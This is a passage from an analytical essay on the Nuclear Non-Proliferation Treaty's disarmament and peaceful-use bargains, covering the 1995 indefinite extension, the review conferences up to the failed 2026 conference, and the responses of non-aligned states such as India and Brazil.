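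Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing how many it has. On 2 March 2026, President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said that France would no longer disclose its size (Flatoff, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). This is the first French increase since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026). Macron's new policy also allows French nuclear aircraft to deploy temporarily in other countries, and by June ten NATO members were discussing co-operation with France or had said they intended to.

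The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) put the cost of operating and modernising American nuclear forces at $946 billion over the decade, a quarter more than the office's estimate two years earlier. Jonathan Landay of Reuters noted that the new estimate left out an 81 per cent cost overrun on Sentinel, the new land-based missile.

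Replacing an old missile does not by itself breach Article VI, since a country can maintain a force while negotiating it away. But the new weapons are meant for the second half of the century. Sentinel is so late that the missile it replaces will stay in service until at least 2050. Governments do not spend this much on weapons they expect to negotiate away soon.

Non-nuclear-weapon states also have less information for judging disarmament than they had in 2010, because New START's declarations have ended and Britain and France are silent about their arsenals.

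### The nuclear powers' defence

The nuclear powers have a better case for having honoured Article VI than their critics usually allow. The American stockpile stood at 31,255 warheads in 1967, just before the treaty opened for signature. By 2009 it had fallen 84 per cent, according to a Pentagon statement reproduced in The Physics Factbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, and it has since fallen to about 3,700. Britain has less than half the warheads it had in the 1970s and now relies only on submarine missiles. France dismantled its land-based missiles. By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced an end to producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Article VI asks for effective measures to end the arms race, and for about two decades after 1987 the race its drafters had in mind stopped and reversed.

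Because Article VI binds every party, each nuclear power can also say that it lacks a willing partner. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), argued that Russia had already stopped implementing New START, so extending it would have bound only the United States. DiNanno told diplomats in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). The growth of China's nuclear arsenal strengthens that argument. China's ambassador for disarmament replied that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

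The most ambitious part of the defence is the argument that diplomats should work on easing rivalries and on ways of verifying disarmament before they press for cuts. In 2018 the United States brought a paper on "creating the conditions" for nuclear disarmament to a preparatory meeting for the next review conference. It soon changed "conditions" to "environment", which sounded less like a list of demands. Christopher Ford, the official who had set out the narrow reading of Article VI in 2007, led the initiative as an assistant secretary of state, and in July 2019 officials from more than 40 countries met in Washington to begin work on it. Ford argued that governments keep nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, so demands for cuts that ignore those threats will fail.

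The treaty's preamble gives this view some support, since it speaks of easing international tension and strengthening trust "in order to facilitate" the elimination of nuclear weapons. History supports it more strongly. The major reductions followed the end of the Cold War, and they slowed and then stopped when relations between Washington and Moscow worsened again.

### Who decides when conditions are right

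If easing tension leads to disarmament, as this defence holds, it should have done so in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had gone, Russia wanted Western help, and China had fewer than 250 warheads. The United States and Russia made very deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, and none of the five nuclear powers opened negotiations on eliminating their arsenals. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, and that this is contrary to the treaty's "objective and spirit".

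The cuts are also easier to reverse than one might expect from the percentages. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. Thousands of assembled warheads are in reserve, and the legal limits that kept them there have expired. Rebuilding a Cold War arsenal would take many years, but a government could undo much of New START's effect by putting reserve warheads back on missiles it already has. The 1987 treaty eliminated one class of missile, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

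Nobody has said what the conditions for disarmament are. The 2018 initiative set up working groups but produced no test that an outsider could apply, so each nuclear power judges for itself whether the world is safe enough for it to disarm. Each can also cite the others' conduct as a reason to wait. At the 2026 review conference, the American delegation focused on China's build-up and proposed talks among several nuclear powers. A Chinese official replied that Washington was trying "to shift the responsibility for nuclear disarmament to other countries", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). China holds that the two largest arsenals must shrink first, while Russia's deputy foreign minister said the conditions for a serious dialogue were "fundamentally lacking". Even if all three governments are sincere, these positions keep them from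 negotiating.

Non-nuclear-weapon states therefore cannot tell an honest delay from a permanent one. None of this shows that security is unimportant, or that the United States should disarm while Russia and China arm. The record of cuts rebuts the charge that the United States and Russia did nothing, but it is weak evidence that they ever intended to disarm completely. China cannot cite such a record, because its arsenal has more than tripled since 1975.

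### Sharing peaceful technology

The nuclear powers have kept their Article IV promise to help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully better than their promise to disarm. Much of the help goes through the IAEA's technical co-operation programme, which supports about 150 countries and territories. Most of it has little to do with power stations. The agency trains radiotherapy staff, helps plant breeders use radiation to produce hardier crops, and helps control insect pests by releasing sterilised males, a method that rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly in the 1990s.

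The programme's main fund gets only roughly 100 million euros a year, about a thousandth of what the United States plans to spend annually on its nuclear forces. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, whereas IAEA members must pay towards the budget that funds inspections, and developing countries have complained about this difference for decades. Not all of the assistance can be credited to Article IV, because the IAEA is older than the NPT and helps its member states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Pakistan, which has not joined, also receives assistance.

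Countries get power reactors through commercial sales, which depend on money and politics. South Korea built four reactors for the United Arab Emirates, and Russia has contracted to build plants in Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey. Most developing members have never had a power reactor, mainly because of the cost.

The main dispute is over enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce both reactor fuel and the material for a bomb. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven supplier countries began meeting privately in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published export guidelines in 1978 and asked its members to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons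 programme, the group agreed to supply reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities.

The suppliers had a sound reason for the new restraint on sensitive technology, since India had just shown that a country could use civilian nuclear purchases to make an explosive. Article IV also ties the right to peaceful nuclear energy to the promise not to make weapons. But the restraint applied to NPT members as well, although India had never joined. The members had accepted inspections under a treaty that promised them the "fullest possible exchange", and then a group of exporters to which most of them did not belong decided what that phrase meant.

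### The exemption for India

On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspections. President George W. Bush had promised India civilian nuclear trade three years earlier, as part of a wider effort to build closer ties, and American diplomats pressed hard for the exemption. The group acts by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the countries that resisted the exemption until the last days.

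In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA inspection, accept an Additional Protocol and maintain its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the arrangement because it brought more of India's programme under inspection than decades of isolation had. India did not have to join the NPT, stop making bomb material or give up any weapons.

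For many NPT members this was worse than slow delivery, because access to civilian trade was part of what they got for renouncing weapons and accepting full inspections. At the 1995 conference that extended the treaty, they had agreed that new customers should have to meet both conditions. Now India could buy reactors and uranium while keeping its bombs. Critics added that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. India's arsenal has grown from about 38 warheads in 2005 to about 190, but it was expanding anyway, so it is unclear how much the imports helped.

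Pakistan asked for the same treatment but did not get it. China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, saying that an agreement made before China joined the suppliers group in 2004 covered them. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China objected, saying that members should belong to the NPT.

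## How non-nuclear states lost their leverage: the 1995 extension and the review conferences

Non-nuclear-weapon states have had one real chance to penalize the five nuclear powers for neglecting Article VI, in the spring of 1995. The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 would have made the treaty permanent. Allies such as Italy and West Germany did not want to be bound permanently, so the final text left the choice between permanence and further fixed periods to the 1995 conference. The decision needed a majority, 90 of the 178 parties, and the nuclear powers had five votes and no veto.

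The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted to make the treaty permanent. They needed the votes of dozens of governments that had been complaining for 25 years about the lack of progress on disarmament.

### The ways of extending the treaty

Shortly before the conference, South African officials drew up a chart of the options for extending the treaty. The options differed mainly in what it would take to end the treaty. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026), written by one of those officials, reproduces the chart.

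| Option | What would end the treaty | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Nothing, though single members could still withdraw | Western states, Russia and many others (111 sponsors by the end) |
| One fixed period | The end of the period | Nigeria, before the conference |
| Successive periods, renewed automatically | A majority vote to stop | Indonesia and 13 other states, with periods of 25 years |
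| Successive periods, each needing a vote | The lack of a majority for renewal | South African diplomats until April 1995, with periods of 15 years |

Mexico proposed a variant of the first option, with a list of disarmament measures attached.

A vote at each renewal would have given non-nuclear states the most leverage, because the treaty would have lapsed unless a majority voted to renew it each time. It was also their riskiest option, since a lapse would have released their neighbours from the treaty too. Automatic renewal was safer but gave them less leverage, because anyone who wanted to punish the nuclear powers would have had to persuade a majority to end a treaty that protected most of its members. Malaysia, a sponsor of Indonesia's plan, told the conference that the plan would in effect have made the treaty indefinite while keeping a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear powers'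 compliance, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995).

### The campaign for permanence

Before the conference, the nuclear powers changed their policies where a change would win votes. The United States dropped its demand for a right to leave a future test-ban treaty after ten years. Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, six days before the opening, the Security Council adopted a resolution on protecting non-nuclear members of the treaty against nuclear attack. The nuclear powers hardly changed their positions on export controls or on funding for nuclear medicine and agriculture. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, calls this approach a "lowest cost strategy" in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research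 (UNIDIR).

Canada organised the effort to gather votes for permanent extension. Its officials listed 74 governments to lobby in March and April, of which 28 were undecided and 19 were leaning against permanence. From 19 April they collected signatures for a one-sentence decision that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". They had 65 signatures by 1 May, reached the necessary 90 on 4 May and submitted the proposal the next day with 103. These figures come from *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995). Tariq Rauf was a member of the Canadian delegation.

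The opponents never united behind an alternative. Egypt would not endorse any option without progress on getting Israel to join the treaty. Indonesia and Iran wanted to extend the treaty for successive periods, but they did not settle on 25 years as the length of each until a Non-Aligned Movement meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, in the second week of the conference. The movement failed to agree on a common position at that meeting. Rauf and Johnson think the 25-year plan might have attracted wider support if the movement's leaders had proposed it months earlier.

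Many governments resented the lobbying. Rauf and Johnson acknowledge that the pressure was sometimes heavy, but argue that most states had decided for themselves that their security required a permanent treaty or something close to it. If this is right, most non-nuclear states were bargaining with support for an extension that they would have given anyway, which helps explain why they got so little in return.

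### South Africa's change of course

South Africa proposed the terms of the eventual deal. Under apartheid it had built six nuclear devices. It then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991 and the Non-Aligned Movement in 1994, which gave it credibility with both sides.

South Africa's diplomats favoured extending the treaty for successive periods, with a vote at each renewal. On 1 April 1995, in Pretoria, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them. He thought the treaty was too important to put at risk and wanted South Africa to support a permanent extension, accompanied by a set of principles that would carry moral weight. Officials drafted the principles overnight, and on 19 April the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, presented them to the conference as a "yardstick" for measuring what members had achieved.

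Morojele (1995), in *A Crisis of Identity*, recorded critics at home saying that the government had bowed to American pressure. President Clinton and General Colin Powell had both written to Nelson Mandela in February to ask for support, but Washington probably did not dictate Mbeki's answer. Onderco and Van Wyk (2019), in *Birth of a norm champion*, conclude from archives and interviews that earlier accounts overstated the effect of American pressure, and they note that Washington also lobbied seventy other countries. Du Preez, who attended the Pretoria meeting, also found no evidence that pressure changed Mbeki's mind, but says that the February letters prompted the meeting.

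Dhanapala used the South African proposals as the basis for private talks among about 25 delegations. By then, many non-aligned leaders expected the treaty to be extended permanently and, according to Rauf and Johnson, saw these talks as their only remaining hope of leverage.

### What the non-nuclear states got for permanence

On 11 May the conference adopted three decisions and a resolution, all without a vote. Their texts are in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1995).

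Decision 1 strengthened the review process. Conferences would continue every five years, with a ten-day preparatory meeting in each of the three years before. Each conference would judge past performance and identify further steps.

Decision 2 set out "principles and objectives". On disarmament, it called for a test-ban treaty by 1996, immediate negotiations to end the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal. Malaysia and like-minded states had asked for specific measures with deadlines, including a deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers refused, "seemingly confident of numbers", as the Malaysian delegate put it.

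Decision 3 made the treaty permanent. The conference decided that "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty would continue indefinitely. This wording let governments that opposed permanence accept that the majority existed without joining it. Malaysia and Nigeria both put their disagreement on record immediately afterwards.

Arab states acquiesced to the treaty's extension in return for the resolution. Fourteen of them had submitted a draft that highlighted Israel's absence from the treaty and its uninspected nuclear facilities, but the United States would not accept a text that singled out Israel. The compromise called on all states in the region "without exception" to join the treaty, and on governments to take practical steps towards a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored it, which gave it extra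 weight.

Supporters called the result a "package deal", and *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell 2020) uses the same term. But permanence was legally binding, while the promises that accompanied it were political commitments. Iran's delegate described the outcome as a "conditional indefinite extension". Rauf and Johnson disagree, because nothing in the decisions would undo permanence if the nuclear powers failed to keep their promises, and the text supports them. The non-nuclear states had agreed to permanence at a single meeting and could not take it back, whereas the nuclear powers had promised work for later years. In this respect the 1995 deal repeated the original bargain of 1968.

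Compromise became harder within a day of the treaty's permanent extension. On 12 May the conference tried to agree on a final declaration about the treaty's first 25 years and failed, mainly because of disputes over disarmament. Rauf and Johnson report that Britain and France in particular were reluctant to compromise further once they had secured the extension. The non-aligned leaders were angry enough to resist compromise too. Both sides rejected a proposal to reuse the disarmament language they had adopted the day before.

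### Whether the non-nuclear states could have held out for more

The Canadian list may have overstated the support for permanence. According to du Preez, many non-aligned delegations signed it without instructions from their capitals and would probably have voted for an alternative. Two advocacy groups that surveyed the conference speeches counted 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional permanence and about 92 that were undecided or favoured something else.

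The members never settled whether the vote would be open or secret, and the secretariat prepared for both. Malaysia said that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. In an open vote, permanent extension would very likely have won, because few governments would have voted against a proposal they had sponsored. Contrary to du Preez's recollection, the list of sponsors of Canada's proposal was public. It was read out in a plenary session on 5 May, and the Final Document prints the names.

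Rejecting permanent extension would not have guaranteed disarmament either. With 25-year periods, the first renewal would have fallen due in 2020, but the pandemic delayed that year's conference to 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and du Preez doubts that members could have agreed on another period. Indonesia's plan would not have required them to agree, because renewal was automatic. But the plan that South Africa's diplomats first favoured would have made the treaty's survival depend on a vote during the war. Russia could not have blocked renewal alone, since a majority would have been enough, but Mbeki's reluctance to take such risks with the treaty is understandable.

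Even so, a renewal date would have given the nuclear powers a reason to show some progress as it approached. After 1995 they had no such date. A dissatisfied member could still complain at a review conference or withdraw on its own, though withdrawing would do it considerable harm.

### What a review conference can do

A review conference lasts about four weeks. Delegates work in three main committees, on disarmament, inspections and peaceful uses, and try to agree on a document that the whole conference can adopt. Their task under the treaty is to review its operation "with a view to assuring" that members are realising its purposes and provisions. They can record judgements, recommend steps and set the dates of future meetings, but they have no power to amend the treaty or to suspend or penalise a member.

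The rules of procedure allow votes, but members have avoided them by custom. Dhanapala credits the "magnanimity and good sense" of the Non-Aligned Movement, which usually had a majority for its positions. Restraint was also practical, because the nuclear powers would have ignored a disarmament text that passed over their objections, and the General Assembly already passes resolutions of that kind every year.

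Under the consensus custom, any member can veto a text by objecting to it, but the veto is more useful to the nuclear powers. A nuclear power that blocks a strong paragraph on disarmament gets what it wanted, whereas if Indonesia or Mexico blocks a weak one, the conference ends without a document and the nuclear powers are under no more pressure than before. A non-nuclear state can therefore use its veto to protest or to embarrass, but rarely to win concessions.

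Rauf and Johnson warned as early as 1995 that consensus led either to deadlock or to texts so diluted that they meant almost nothing. They suggested that future conferences record members' disagreements alongside any recommendations they could agree on, but the 2026 conference was still trying to agree on a single text.

### What became of the commitments

After 1995 the non-nuclear states won further promises at two successful conferences. In 2000 the nuclear powers accepted thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament, after private talks with the New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven states that included Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and South Africa. In 2010 the members adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament.

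| Commitment | Date agreed | Wording | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | 1995 | Negotiations to finish "no later than 1996" | Finished in 1996 but not in force. It still lacks nine required ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia |
| Ban on producing bomb material | 1995 | "Immediate commencement and early conclusion" of negotiations | No treaty; talks have been stalled for decades |
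| Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995 | "Practical steps" towards a verifiable zone | No zone. Israel remains outside the NPT and has stayed away from UN talks on the subject |
| Thirteen steps | 2000 | "Unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals, with interim measures | All five keep their arsenals, and several interim measures have failed |
| 64-point action plan | 2010 | Nuclear powers to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" all types of nuclear weapons, among many other actions | Further American and Russian cuts under New START, which has expired; no plan for elimination |

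The test-ban treaty was the only disarmament item in the 1995 package with a deadline, and the negotiators met it. The deadline may have contributed little, because the talks were already well advanced and four of the five nuclear powers had stopped testing. China and France both tested again soon after the conference. The 1995 decision set no date for the treaty to come into force, and thirty years later it still hasn't. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The promise was still valuable, because the treaty has helped to make nuclear tests very rare.

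The ban on producing bomb material has done worse. Without a treaty, the nuclear powers that voluntarily stopped production can start again. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, a report on the 2026 conference, Rauf (2026) says that China is separating plutonium again and that the United States plans to resume producing highly enriched uranium by 2030. Both materials also have uses other than weapons, which is one reason a ban with inspections would be useful.

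The thirteen steps, agreed in 2000, were the most specific promise the five nuclear powers had made. They called for the START II arms-reduction treaty to come into force, for the United States and Russia to preserve their treaty limiting missile defences, and for members to conclude a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs within five years if possible. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, START II never came into force, and the five years passed without a ban. No nuclear power was penalised under the NPT for any of this, which makes it less surprising that the five accepted such strong language.

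### The failures before 2026

The 1995 conference adopted its decisions but no final declaration. Of the ten other review conferences, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 reached an agreed result. The rest failed for different reasons.

Disputes over disarmament caused the early failures at the review conferences. In 1980 members could not agree on how well the nuclear powers were meeting Article VI, and in 1990 Mexico held out for a commitment to a test ban.

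The 2005 review conference failed for several reasons. The Bush administration no longer supported all of the thirteen steps and resisted references to them. Egypt wanted the conference to acknowledge those commitments and the Middle East resolution, while Iran objected to criticism of its nuclear programme. The delegates spent well over half of their four weeks on procedure.

The immediate reason the 2015 conference failed to adopt a final document was a dispute over the Middle East. The 2010 conference had promised a meeting in 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the region, but the meeting never took place. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a new proposal for such a meeting. In 2022 Russia alone rejected the text, because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied. Neither dispute was about cuts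 in the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states, but the Middle East dispute did involve an unkept promise, since Arab states had accepted the treaty's permanent extension partly in return for the 1995 resolution calling for the zone.

A regional dispute can also hide how little the rest of a text contains. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) recalls that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid widespread disappointment with drafts that many delegates considered weak. The same happened on a larger scale in 2026.

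### Five drafts in 2026

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, circulated a first draft early in the second week to leave time for bargaining. The text shrank from 13 pages in that draft to eight in the fifth and last, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

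Some of the shrinkage was deliberate, since Viet wanted a short text without much to argue about. But the disarmament section lost more than excess words. The United Nations lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last, including:

- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- the principle that a permanent treaty does not entitle the five to permanent possession of nuclear weapons
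- criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals
- a successor to New START
- a halt to the production of bomb material
- no first use of nuclear weapons.

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers "worked together to methodically eliminate" elements that would have committed them to specific actions. In public, the United States and China attacked each other's nuclear policies throughout the conference. Flatoff and Kimball work for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, and the UN's comparison shows what was removed but not who removed it. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the five forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations.

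That last deletion left the draft weaker than the treaty. The draft still referred to Article VI, but where members might have expected a call for disarmament negotiations, paragraph 4 offered "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). An American delegate offered one explanation in closing remarks that Rauf quotes: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty."

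Proposals to make the five nuclear-weapon states answer questions were also weakened. Earlier drafts called for them to present national reports for interactive discussion in every review cycle. The final draft, Elbahtimy writes, called only for a private session in the next cycle.

The non-nuclear states did win one argument. The United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the text, but a large majority of members kept it in. The final draft stressed that nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the treaty and maintain their halts to testing.

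### The dispute over paragraph 15

The conference never took a decision on the final draft because the United States and Iran could not agree on paragraph 15. That paragraph expressed concern about breaches of inspection agreements and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

Before the conference, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again from late February 2026. On the first day of the conference, the American delegation objected to Iran serving as one of its vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. The United States then insisted that the document fault Iran by name. Iran refused to be the only country singled out, and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on facilities that had been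 under IAEA inspection.

Viet cut other disputed passages in the hope of a deal. In the last round, Viet removed paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the safety of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Russia had apparently objected to them, and their removal angered Japan, South Korea and several European states. Viet also cut a paragraph on American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. Paragraph 15 stayed, in square brackets to show that members had not agreed on it.

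On the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text to the conference. Doing so would have forced either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to object in public. Viet told reporters that "no one" had blocked consensus and explained his decision as a way to stay neutral. The decision also meant that no government had to take formal responsibility for the failure.

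The American delegation then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia and China objected to adopting one part of the package without the rest, so the conference adopted neither the modest reporting session nor anything else in the package. It did set the dates of the next cycle, which ends with a review conference in 2031.

### An empty document and a missing one

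Observers disagree about why the 2026 review conference failed. Chatham House considers the Iran conflict the primary cause and treats the weakening of the disarmament text as a separate problem. Rauf calls Iran only the proximate cause and blames the nuclear-armed states and their allies for how little the text contained.

The dispute over Iran largely explains why the conference adopted no document, while disagreement over disarmament largely explains why the draft contained so little. No account of the final day mentions a non-nuclear state that was ready to block the draft because its disarmament section was too weak. The New Agenda Coalition, which had negotiated the thirteen steps in 2000, complained afterwards that non-nuclear states had shown "considerable flexibility" and the nuclear powers too little. The United States said it would have joined a consensus on the final draft.

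If the United States and Iran had agreed on wording, the conference would probably have counted as the first success in 16 years, even though its text would have asked the nuclear powers for dialogue rather than negotiations. The contents of the drafts are therefore better evidence for judging Article VI than whether a conference ended in agreement.

A regional conflict does not have to make a review conference fail, either. Chatham House points to 1985, when nuclear arsenals were close to their peak and Israel had recently destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union set their quarrels aside and helped produce a consensus. In 2026 the major powers put their disputes with each other ahead of agreeing on a document, even though they had already removed most of what they disliked from it.

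## How non-aligned states responded: protest, refusal and the ban treaty

After 1995, the non-nuclear states could no longer bargain over the treaty's renewal, and nobody enforced the promises they received at review conferences. They could still complain, refuse to do more than the treaty required, or write new rules among themselves. Complaints did little more than embarrass the nuclear powers, but refusals denied them inspection and export rules they wanted. The United States was worried enough about a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons that it lobbied its allies to vote against negotiating it. That treaty has now been signed or joined by 101 countries.

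### The Non-Aligned Movement's demand for a timetable

The Non-Aligned Movement has long wanted a schedule for disarmament, which the drafters left out of Article VI. In August 1996, 28 developing countries, most of them members of the movement, proposed eliminating nuclear weapons in three phases ending in 2020. They put the plan to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva. In 1998 the movement's ministers asked the conference to begin talks that year on a phased programme "within a specified time", according to Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). The conference decides by consensus, so any nuclear power could block the talks, and they never began.

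The movement did better in the UN General Assembly, where it has enough votes to pass resolutions. Indonesia, acting for the movement, introduced the request that led to the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The members had dropped a first attempt in 1993 after lobbying by nuclear powers, but the Assembly passed the request a year later by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The court found that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, and the members have cited that finding ever since.

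The Non-Aligned Movement's broad membership means that many states back its complaints, but it also weakens them somewhat, because the members include three nuclear-armed states: India, Pakistan and North Korea. When the movement's leaders met in Durban in September 1998, four months after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, they did not condemn either country. Neither had broken the NPT, since neither had joined it, but the leaders' silence made it easier for the five nuclear powers to dismiss the movement as selective.

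### India's case against "nuclear apartheid"

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Singh, then a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests that autumn in the American journal Foreign Affairs.

Singh's argument began with the complaint that India was being treated unequally. India had called for a test ban in 1954, a non-discriminatory non-proliferation treaty in 1965 and a phased plan for abolition in 1988. The nuclear powers had rejected most of its proposals while continuing to rely on nuclear weapons for their own safety. If deterrence works in the West, Singh asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" According to him, NATO, Russia, China, the Americas and US allies in Asia all had some form of nuclear protection, and only Africa and southern Asia did not. He called these double standards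 "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

Singh put much of the blame on the 1995 extension. Singh wrote that India could have lived with an undeclared nuclear option in a world that had not formally accepted nuclear weapons, but that making the NPT permanent had "legitimized in perpetuity the existing nuclear arsenals". The following year, negotiators wrote the test-ban treaty so that it could not come into force without India, and Singh considered this coercion.

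Singh's reading of the 1995 decisions is too strong, because they named the elimination of nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. But many non-aligned members of the NPT feared the same thing. At the 2026 review conference, delegates deleted a draft sentence saying that the treaty's permanence does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to permanent arsenals. That deletion makes Singh's reading look less far-fetched than it did in 1998.

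Singh has more difficulty explaining the chronology. India first tested in 1974, 21 years before the extension. By Singh's account, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri was looking into an underground explosion in the mid-1960s, after China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. Singh also complained at length about Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan, and wrote that India had made its nuclear decisions "guided only by its national interest". The discrimination was real and India had opposed it for decades, but India also had two hostile neighbours and a weapons option it did not want to lose.

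The tests also did nothing for the countries that still had no nuclear weapons. Singh declared in a section of the article headed "Join the Club" that India was now a nuclear weapons state. India continued to call for worldwide abolition, but it had solved its own problem by joining the nuclear-armed states.

Some Indian opponents of the bomb denied that India had tested on principle. An essay in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that opposition to "nuclear apartheid" had nothing to do with the decision, and that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a public desire for international recognition. That desire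 is hard to separate from the grievance over nuclear apartheid, since the NPT recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state but not India.

Washington imposed sanctions after the tests. Ten years later it led the campaign that exempted India from the nuclear suppliers' rule on full inspections.

### Brazil and the Additional Protocol

Singh counted all of the Americas as under US nuclear protection. Brazil rejects that description. It wrote in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's review conference, that it belongs to no nuclear alliance and that no nuclear umbrella protects it. Brazil is only an observer in the Non-Aligned Movement but often sides with it on disarmament.

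Brazil's Congress approved membership of the NPT in 1998 on the understanding that effective measures would follow to end the arms race and eliminate nuclear weapons. That understanding is written into a Brazilian decree and binds no other country. Once it had joined, Brazil could not take back its renunciation of nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty, but it could refuse further commitments, such as the Additional Protocol.

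The IAEA drew up the model text of the protocol in 1997, after inspectors had missed much of Iraq's weapons programme. Inspectors working under an ordinary agreement concentrate on declared nuclear material. The protocol also lets them visit, often at short notice, places that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges.

Brazil's *National Strategy of Defense* (2008) made it official policy to accept no extension of the NPT's restrictions "until the nuclear weapon states advance in the central premise of the Treaty", meaning their own disarmament. In 2015 Brazil explicitly applied the same condition to new inspection commitments, and added that governments must not use non-proliferation "as a pretext to impose additional obligations" on countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons. Its position was unchanged on 5 May 2026, when Brazil (2026)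 told the review conference that Additional Protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and cannot be a condition for exercising rights under the treaty.

Brazil is right that it has no legal duty to add a protocol. Article III requires only a full inspection agreement, which Brazil has, and the 2010 review conference confirmed that each state decides for itself whether to go further. Brazil also has a good inspection record. It reported in 2015 that all 25 of its nuclear facilities were open to inspectors from the IAEA and from a joint agency it set up with Argentina in 1991, and that the two bodies made about 60 inspections a year.

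The refusal also protects Brazilian projects. In the 2008 strategy, the disarmament condition comes immediately after plans to build a nuclear-powered submarine and to produce its fuel on an industrial scale. NTI's *Brazil's New Defense Strategy* points out that the protocol would give inspectors greater access to the navy's enrichment work in particular. Brazil quarrelled with the IAEA in 2004 over how much inspectors could see of the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and in 2015 it again claimed a right to protect "proprietary and commercial information" about enrichment. The submarine is legal, and Brazil says it will carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. Since 2022, Brazil has been discussing special inspection procedures for the fuel with both agencies.

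Brazil's condition has the same defect as Article VI, since it never specified how far the nuclear powers must "advance". The United States and Russia reduced their deployed forces under New START after 2011, and Brazil did not change its position. Brazil came closest to setting a test in 2015, when it asked the five nuclear powers for a clear commitment on a time frame for eliminating their arsenals.

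### Egypt's condition

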